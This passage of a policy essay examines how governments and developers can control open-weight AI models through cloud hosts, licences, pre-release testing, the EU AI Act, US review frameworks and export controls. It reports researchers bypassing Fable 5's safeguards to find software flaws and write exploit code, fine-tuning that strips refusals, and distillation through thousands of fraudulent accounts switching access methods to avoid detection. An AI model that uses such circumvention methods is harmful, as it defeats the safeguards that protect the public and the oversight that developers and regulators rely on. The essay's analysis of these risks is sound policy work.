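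That agrees with an August 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Both figures probably understate the delay for some dangerous abilities. Mathematics contests test reasoning, which developers have been good at teaching to small models, but small models can store fewer obscure facts about laboratory work.

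Control through cloud companies matters most after a large open-weight model gains a dangerous ability and before a laptop-sized one does. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Z.AI, also called Zhipu, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. If laptop-sized models reach that level 8 to 12 months after the frontier did, the period when cloud companies matter most will last three to seven months.

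This figure is rough because the estimates come from different abilities, but it suggests where the method is worth using. A delay of a few months gives software companies time to fix many of the flaws that an attack tool would exploit. The same delay helps much less against a biological weapon, because vaccines and other defences take longer than software fixes.

The largest models will probably keep needing servers, because developers use extra memory to make them better. A rule that always applies to the best models, such as a licence fee for hosting them, can therefore be enforced through cloud companies for years. But a ban on a particular ability becomes harder to enforce each time a smaller model gains that ability.

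### Licences as private enforcement

Some developers also try to use licences to control their models through the companies that run them. Under the hosting clause in K3's licence, for example, companies that host the model need an agreement with Moonshot AI if they earn more than $20 million a year. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models already earns more than that.

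A developer's power to enforce such terms depends partly on whether copyright covers weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that it mostly does not. Copyright protects human expression, and a court could see weights as purely functional numbers that a training program produced. The developer's best answer is that people chose the data and designed the training, but those choices don't determine any particular number in the file. No court had settled the question when they wrote. Developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought money or a court order to enforce its terms.

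Whether copyright protects a model matters most when someone passes the model on. Suppose a developer gives a model to Ann on condition that she doesn't use it for surveillance, and Ann passes it to Ben, who has agreed to nothing. Copyright would still bind Ben, because he would need permission to copy the model. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely on its contract with Ann, and a contract generally binds only the people who made it. The developer could sue Ann if she had promised not to share the model, but it would have little claim against Ben.

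Even the first person to download a model may not have agreed to any terms. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless users had notice of them. The developer has a much better case if people must click "I accept" before downloading, though this still doesn't bind anyone who gets the file from those people.

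Chae and colleagues also examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that only 21.2 percent had a policy on acceptable uses. Standard licences that allow almost any use covered 61.4 percent. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the models' permissive licences nor their documentation on Hugging Face mentions it. A user accused of breaking the policy could reply that the licence allowed the use.

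In the United States, federal copyright law can also override a developer's state-law contract claim if the claim would recreate copyright in something the law leaves free to copy. Federal appeals courts differ on how broadly this applies. Henderson and Lemley think terms against building a competing model are even harder to enforce than terms against harmful use.

The remedies also suit commercial terms better than safety terms. If copyright applies, the owner can send takedown notices, ask a court to stop the use and sometimes claim damages without proving a loss. A contract claim usually pays only for what the developer lost. If a cloud company earned $10 million from a model and had promised the developer a fifth of it, the developer lost $2 million. If someone used the model to write scam emails, the victims lost money, but the developer may have no loss to claim. Henderson and Lemley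 also think federal laws against hacking and breaking digital locks would help little, because someone who downloads a public file has usually done neither.

They conclude that legislatures, rather than private companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid, because a developer's terms can stop honest research and shield the developer from competition. Their conclusion is right for limits on harmful use. A developer has little reason to pursue a fraudster who owes it no money, whereas a prosecutor can act for the victims.

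Hosting fees are easier to collect, even if the developer's copyright is doubtful. A large cloud company has little to gain from testing that copyright in court, and its customers want to know that it can legally sell the model. Developers can also offer technical help in return for the fees. Before releasing K3's weights, Moonshot AI worked with hosting companies on the technical details of running the model. Outlook Business reports that in July the IT company Chinasoft International said it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot.

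An agreement to share revenue can also make government enforcement easier. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the US government prohibit merely using downloaded weights, since a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. The government has clearer powers to block a signed revenue-sharing contract, because it is an ordinary business transaction.

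### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

A dispute in March 2026 showed how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a company is following a licence. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer who goes by Fynn had intercepted the tool's internet traffic and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". But The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot's staff.

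Some people suspected that Cursor had used K2.5 without permission. In a statement on 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, as part of "an authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names K2.5 as the starting point and describes Cursor's further training.

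These statements settle whether Cursor had permission to use the model, but not whether it had to display the model's name. Like K3's licence, earlier Kimi licences required products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to show the name. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year, or over $80 million a month. VentureBeat therefore suggested that Cursor might have breached this requirement. But Cursor got its licence through Fireworks, and that agreement may have replaced the public terms. Moonshot did not complain about the missing name in its statement.

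The discovery depended on a careless label. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. After that, an outsider would have had to test the model's answers, and Cursor's extra training would have made the results harder to interpret. Fireworks, however, knew which model it was hosting, so a regulator with the power to ask hosting companies for their records could have found out by writing to Fireworks.

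Public attention changed what Cursor disclosed, although nobody sued it. Political pressure may now change which models it uses. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November Anysphere told the two House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models "because of geopolitical risk".

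## What can be enforced before a model is released?

Rules are easiest to enforce before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer normally still holds every copy and a government that wants to stop the model has to deal with only one company. A day after publication, thousands of people would have copies. The main difficulty before release is deciding which models to hold back.

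### Few developers, in plain sight

Training a frontier model takes more computing power than almost anyone has. The European Union's AI Act and a regulatory framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June both use a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If a top-end chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for a month. At $5 an hour per chip, the run costs about $35 million, not counting salaries and failed attempts.

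Developers announce their releases because they want people to use the models, so an agency is almost certain to notice a violation. This keeps the necessary penalty low. If a developer can earn an extra $50 million by skipping the required tests and releasing early, a penalty slightly above $50 million will deter it. If the chance of being caught were 1 in 1,000, as it was for American file sharers, the penalty would have to exceed $50 billion.

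Dishonest testing is harder to detect than an unauthorised release. A developer could choose weak tests or leave out a bad result, and perhaps only its staff would know. Anthropic's framework would prohibit misleading statements about required tests and protect employees who report violations.

A developer can also lose control of a model before releasing it. The framework would require large developers to protect their weights against outsiders and their own staff, and to report a theft within 15 days. Sharing the weights with selected outsiders is also risky. When Meta did this with the first LLaMA, the weights leaked within about a week.

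### Tests, stages, reports, licences and liability

*Required testing* has to cover what a model could do after someone alters it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that this version still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. A regulator could require every developer to run this kind of test. But the test measures only what people can get out of the model with current methods, and the weights will still be public when someone finds better ones.

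A developer that picks its own outside evaluator may pick a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, though it admits that independent evaluation is still immature.

*Staged release*, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, lets a developer learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model. A trial on the developer's own servers is safer than releasing the model's files, but it won't show what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so it can't replace worst-case testing.

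*Duties to report* inform the government and the public without requiring anyone to approve a release. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, is an example. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, the bill required large developers to publish a risk summary before releasing a powerful new model. They also had to report serious incidents, including leaked weights, within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. Developers that break their own published safety commitments face monetary penalties. But the state has no general power to block a release, so a developer could report a serious danger and publish the weights the same day if its own commitments allowed it.

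*Licensing* forbids release until an agency approves the model. It is the strongest of the five instruments because a slow or overworked agency blocks a release just by not acting. For the same reason, it is the easiest to abuse and the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge.

*Liability for foreseeable modification* would make developers pay for harm done with altered copies of their models. Existing law often protects developers from such claims. A new EU directive on product liability covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it is treated as its manufacturer, so a developer could argue that whoever removed the safeguards is responsible. A legislature could reject that argument for changes any developer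 should expect, such as the removal of refusals.

Liability, like a large fine, is limited by what the developer owns. Suppose a developer has $5 billion and releasing its model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $5 million. Liability could therefore make developers more careful about scams and fake nude pictures, but it is weak protection against a pandemic.

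### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks, and exempts open-source models from some of these rules. To qualify, a developer must let people use, change and share the model, and must publish its weights along with information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with *systemic risk*, those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add other models to this group.

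| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follow a copyright policy and summarise the training data publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
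| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights | No | No | Yes |

Kimi K3 is probably close to the threshold or above it. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights in use times the number of training tokens. K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI trained its much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion. K3 might not qualify for the exemption anyway, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to get a separate one.

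Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who do it usually have no duties under this part of the Act.

The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release. Most duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, and CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* notes an exemption for research, testing and development before then. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be well before the model is finished. The Commission can then ask questions while the developer still holds every copy.

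Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

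### Recalling a file

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products built on models, but its definitions show what the words would mean for weights. Withdrawal stops a product from reaching more people, while recall aims to get it back from those who have it, take it out of service or disable it.

Withdrawing an open-weight model means deleting the download page and asking hubs to remove copies. A developer can recall the model from companies it has contracts with, such as cloud providers, but can only ask everyone else to delete their copies.

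The licence may also entitle people to keep the model. Apache 2.0, a common choice for open-weight models, grants permission that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so the developer cannot withdraw it later. A government would need a separate law to ban possessing or using the model.

Recalls of faulty cars work fairly well because owners want safe brakes, and a hospital would probably replace a model that gave dangerous advice. But someone who downloaded a model because it could help with an attack would ignore a recall, and the announcement might alert others to what the model can do. The Commission's power is therefore useful against ordinary defects and commercial services, but if a model has an ability that could cause a catastrophe, the Commission has to act before the model is published.

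### The American review

The United States has chosen voluntary testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order explicitly says it does not authorise a licence or permit requirement.

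Officials showed the framework to companies on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework set a 30-day review period before release. During that time the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who used it. The framework covered state-of-the-art models that posed national security risks, but defined neither term clearly. It also excluded open-weight models and stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

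That exclusion leaves out the models for which a review matters most, because officials get no second chance once the weights are public.

The administration may have changed its mind. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials at the same meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cites a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level abilities. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders can't check whether it covers open-weight models.

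Even with that change, a developer could decline the review. American companies have some reason to take part because they want the government's goodwill. A lobbyist told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never meant to reach Chinese developers.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer can also try to build a rule into the model so that the rule still holds after release. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't achieve this, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge and fine-tuning only has to change how it responds. A model that never learned that knowledge is harder to misuse, because someone would first have to teach it that knowledge.

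In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used software to remove text related to biological threats from training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. These models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Safeguards that other researchers had added to finished models failed after less than a tenth as much training.

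This is a big improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the 550 billion used to train each model, and a well-funded team could use more than the researchers did. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or found with a search tool. The models were small, and a frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary science it learned.

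Filters also miss documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the harm from such mistakes by training a model to store its knowledge of a chosen subject in a separate group of weights, which they then deleted. They tested this with biology in a model of 254 million weights. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method for suppressing knowledge in a finished model. The result is promising, but Kimi K3 is about 11,000 times larger than the model they tested.

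Both methods suit subjects that a developer can separate from the rest of what a model needs to know. For example, few users need a model that knows how to make a virus more dangerous. Computer attacks are harder to separate, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing it. A developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would probably end up with a model that is bad at programming.

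A government that wants developers to filter their training data has to require it before training begins. If an agency first examines a model a month before release and finds dangerous knowledge in it, filtering the data would then mean repeating the whole training run. Filtering costs much less than retraining, so it would be a reasonable condition for publishing the weights of a very capable model. But it should not replace testing, because one skilled team could restore the missing knowledge and publish the resulting model for everyone else.

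### Would required testing amount to a ban?

In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia organised an industry letter in defence of open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights increase competition and let many more people find and fix flaws. OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days later, but Anthropic did not.

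Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then set out Anthropic's position. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good". Like the reporter Tony Peng, Amodei thinks that a ban on American businesses would not stop attackers. Amodei wants three other measures:

- tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China
- a crackdown on large-scale distillation
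- mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

In the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) replied that these conditions would ban whatever makes good open-weight models possible. Distillation helps smaller developers catch up at low cost. Masnick asks what a crackdown on distillation would add to safety if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them. Mandatory testing could also become a routine that only the largest companies can afford. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, similarly worries about regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)).

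Masnick is right that a distillation rule adds little to a good safety test when the worry is misuse by criminals. But Amodei's main argument for the rule is that distillation lets China build stronger military and surveillance systems with fewer chips, and no release test would prevent that. A law on releasing models does not have to settle this argument about national power.

Whether testing amounts to a ban depends on what a model must do to pass. If developers only have to run the tests and publish the results, they can release any model. If models with dangerous abilities must also have safeguards that survive fine-tuning, the most capable open-weight models may fail until those safeguards improve. The rule would then ban publishing those models, but not less capable ones. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* also favours regulating models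 by what they can do rather than by whether their weights are open.

Anthropic's June framework would exempt small companies. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Companies that large can afford testing, which weakens the objection about cost. But the size limits leave a gap that matters more for open weights than for hosted models. A developer that gives its models away may earn too little to meet the revenue threshold, and a dangerous model from a small laboratory spreads as fast as one from a large company.

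Anthropic sells access to hosted models, which compete with free ones, and Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models. These commercial interests are a reason to test both sides' claims, but they don't show which side is wrong.

### The cost of a wrong decision

An agency that wrongly refuses a release can approve the model later, but it can't get the weights back if it wrongly allows one. This is the best argument for being stricter with open weights than with hosted models. But a delay also makes researchers, businesses and people who defend computer systems wait for the model.

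Suppose there is a chance *q* that a model is dangerous and a chance *s* that further testing would reveal it. Holding the model back would then prevent harm worth *H*, while each month of waiting costs the public benefits worth *B*. A delay of *m* months is worthwhile when

*q* × *s* × *H* > *m* × *B*

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model is dangerous, tests would detect the danger half the time, releasing a dangerous model would cause $100 billion of harm, and release would bring $200 million of benefits a month. The left-hand side is then $500 million, which justifies a delay of up to two and a half months. If the developer hosted the model and could switch it off after the first attack, the harm might be only $10 billion, and the justified delay would be about a week. If an equally capable model were already public, *H* would be close to zero and even a short delay would be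 hard to justify.

Nobody knows the true values for a real model, and estimates of *H* can differ a thousandfold. The formula is still useful because it shows that a long delay is justified only if testing has a fair chance of finding something. An agency that has run out of useful tests gains nothing by waiting longer, unless it expects better safeguards or defences soon.

Refusals may also be harder to reverse in practice than in theory. The public will blame an official who approves a model that someone uses in an attack, but hardly anyone will notice if a refusal delays a discovery by a year. The law should therefore set a deadline that officials cannot escape as easily as they could under the old encryption rules.

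Mistakes about hosted models do less harm. Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline in 2026 because of government concerns that Masnick considers baseless. If he is right, the mistake cut off customers only until the model came back.

A developer can reduce the harm from waiting by hosting a model while an agency decides whether its weights can be released. Most businesses would get most of the benefit that way. Some researchers would still lose out because they need the weights to study how a model works inside, and so would some cybersecurity defenders. The Next Web describes a security breach in which an open-weight model did the forensic work after closed tools had refused. Vetted access could help, but only people the developer selects. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gives selected organisations early use of its cyber models to find and fix flaws.

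The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how quickly defenders can respond, and vaccines take much longer than software fixes. Amodei expects biology to favour attackers for this reason. An agency should therefore need less evidence to block the release of a model's weights over a biological danger than over a cyber one.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress sets a much higher bar for blocking a release. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release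 harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after the criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Requiring a risk to be imminent before the government can act makes some sense for a hosted model, because the government can wait for stronger evidence and still have the model shut down. It makes much less sense for open weights, which can't be withheld once they are released. An attacker may have to download the model, remove its safeguards and spend months preparing, so an attack may not be imminent until long after the release.

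## What can a government do about models released abroad?

A release rule binds only developers within a government's jurisdiction. No American agency can make a Chinese laboratory test a model or withhold its weights, and nobody can recall the weights once they are public. A government can still limit what its own companies do with a foreign model, make the next model harder to build, or negotiate with the developer's government. In 2026 American officials considered restricting Chinese models directly, but by December they had acted mainly on chips.

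### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights that month. By 20 July, American officials were considering purchasing restrictions, security warnings and regulatory pressure to discourage companies from using Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Two days later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). He also said that Moonshot had obtained banned Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma in Lawfare.

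Nvidia organised an open letter that came out on 24 July with 25 signatories. It had 77 within days, according to ComplexDiscovery, and more than 230 by September. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength.

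That is a good argument against prohibiting open weights, but it doesn't show that they should be exempt from safety rules. MacCarthy made this objection in Tech Policy Press and said that the campaign had gone too far.

By early December the US government had not banned Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that as of mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods or technology without a licence. On 24 November the Commerce Department added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six companies linked to the computing firm Megaspeed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that the reason was suspected diversion of AI chips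 to China, not distillation.

Diplomacy seems to explain some of the restraint. By June, an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). This weakens the threat of listing as a deterrent, because a laboratory has little reason to change its behavior if its chance of punishment depends mostly on the state of trade talks.

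### What export controls cover

Export controls govern what leaves the United States, so they do not stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model or an American from downloading it. They also cover *deemed exports*, the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the country.

Export controls have rarely applied to model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put some weights on the control list for the first time. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk, and excluded open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

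American export rules exempt published weights because they exempt published software in general, partly to protect free access to information. Just Security points out that controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would end open access. An export control on published weights would in practice ban publishing them. It would also bind only developers under American jurisdiction, so Moonshot could keep publishing its weights.

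Khawam's view that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints" is most convincing for chips. A Chinese laboratory can publish weights without American help, but it wants American chips to train its next model and serve customers. The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese firms. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports Kratsios's allegation that Moonshot had used servers with these chips in Thailand.

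On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at this kind of remote access. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that foreign data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements, because the department sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

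These controls can slow a laboratory down, but enforcing them is also slow. Investigators opened the Megaspeed case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but the government did not list the company until November 2026. By comparison, Moonshot took about a year to go from K2 to K3. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get round any single point of control, and recommends combining limits on training with limits on access to finished models. Neither kind of limit would affect copies of K3 that people already have.

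### The order that switched off Fable 5

The US government has used export law to cut off a hosted model, and it worked within hours. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

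Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the case the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It tested several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. If that is right, the government took an American model off the market over an ability that a Chinese company's model also had.

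On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to notify them quickly of serious bypasses.

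The legal basis was doubtful. People who use a hosted model receive answers to their questions, but never the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and had said that potential access to technology did not by itself count as a release. The department could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. But the rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

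Export law therefore fits badly with what a government can control in practice. It applies most clearly to handing over weights, but it exempts weights that are already public. The legal case for applying it to a hosted model is much weaker, although a hosted model is easy to switch off. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order issued three days later would have come too late to control them.

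### What the other tools reach

Governments have several other ways to act against a foreign model or its developer. Most of them reach companies and leave private copies alone.

| Tool | Who must comply | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone sending controlled American goods or technology to a listed firm | Legal chip sales and some technical help | Downloads of the firm's models |
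| Sanctions | Companies and banks within reach of American law | Payments, investment and revenue sharing | Copies that cost nothing |
| Purchasing ban | Government bodies, and contractors if the law includes them | Official use | Private use |
| App removal | App stores | Casual use of the developer's own service | The weights, and services that other companies run |
| Duty to disclose | Businesses that use the model | Use by companies that fear bad publicity | Use by companies that don't |
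| Conditions on market access | Hosts and businesses in the country | Commercial use of models that fail the conditions | Private copies and use abroad |

The Entity List requires a licence for exports to a listed company. It does not block Americans from using the company's technology, though press reports sometimes describe it that way. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping China's military. The company kept publishing models, including the one that reportedly rivals Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools. The listing may have denied Z.AI some chips, but it did not keep the company's models out of the United States.

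*Sanctions* could hurt Moonshot more, because it earns money from the companies that host K3. They would also frighten hosts and investors who had done nothing unlawful. But the emergency law behind most American sanctions forbids the President from using it to restrict "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that limit in 2020 when they blocked Trump's orders against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Congress later had to pass a separate law requiring app stores and hosting companies to stop carrying TikTok unless its owner sold it. No court has decided whether model weights are informational materials, so a ban on free downloads would also be more likely to survive in court if Congress passed a law authorizing it.

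*Purchasing bans* are the easiest rules to enforce, since a government can inspect its own machines and write conditions into its own contracts. In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices, as did several American states. Such a ban protects official secrets but hardly affects the general supply of models. It also misses Chinese models hidden inside other products.

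A government can act against a foreign developer's app, as Italy did with DeepSeek. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned how DeepSeek handled personal data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The authority then ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights, but this mattered little for privacy, because a business that runs the weights on a server in Milan sends no data to DeepSeek. Removing an app is a reasonable response to a privacy problem with one company's service, but it would do very little about a dangerous ability, which stays in the weights no matter who runs them.

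South Korea used the same tool to bargain. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 while the privacy regulator investigated, and the app returned in April after the company revised its privacy policy. A developer that wants the country's customers will accept conditions like these, but one that only publishes model files for free has much less to lose by refusing.

The Trump administration has also considered making American companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) names Airbnb as an example and describes the idea as a way to "name and shame" users without imposing restrictions. It was unclear in November whether the plan had much support. A disclosure duty would deter only companies that worry about their reputation. But it would make companies find out which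 models they run, and a government would need that information if it later wanted to ban a dangerous model.

*Conditions on market access* suit a safety rule best. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* that governments should require the same safety tests of Chinese models as of any others. Open weights make this easier in one respect, because an agency can download the model and test it without the developer's permission. If the model fails, the agency can order hosts and businesses in its own country not to use it. Like a recall, such an order comes too late to contain a model that helps build weapons.

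A rule based on nationality is also harder to defend than one based on danger, because it could ban a Chinese model that only translates menus while allowing a very dangerous American one. Brookings warns that bans on Chinese models would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate, as it thinks high tariffs on Chinese electric cars have done. A test that applies to every model gives China less reason to retaliate, though officials can still misuse it by writing conditions that only foreign models fail.

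### Distillation across borders

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese company MiniMax of exchanging more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models and switching between access methods to avoid detection.

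A provider cannot easily recognise such a campaign by examining accounts individually. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day over a month, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. The provider has to look for links between accounts, such as shared network addresses and payment details, or thousands of customers asking variations of the same question. Anthropic said it traced the February campaigns partly through network addresses and other data attached to the requests.

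Providers can also make each answer less useful for training another model. A model's *reasoning trace*, the text it writes while working through a problem, is especially valuable because a second model can learn the method from it as well as the result. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, which makes the reasoning harder to extract. It also separated its models from one another more strictly. These measures raise *c*, the trouble of copying, in the condition for deterrence, and they work even against a company that no American court can punish.

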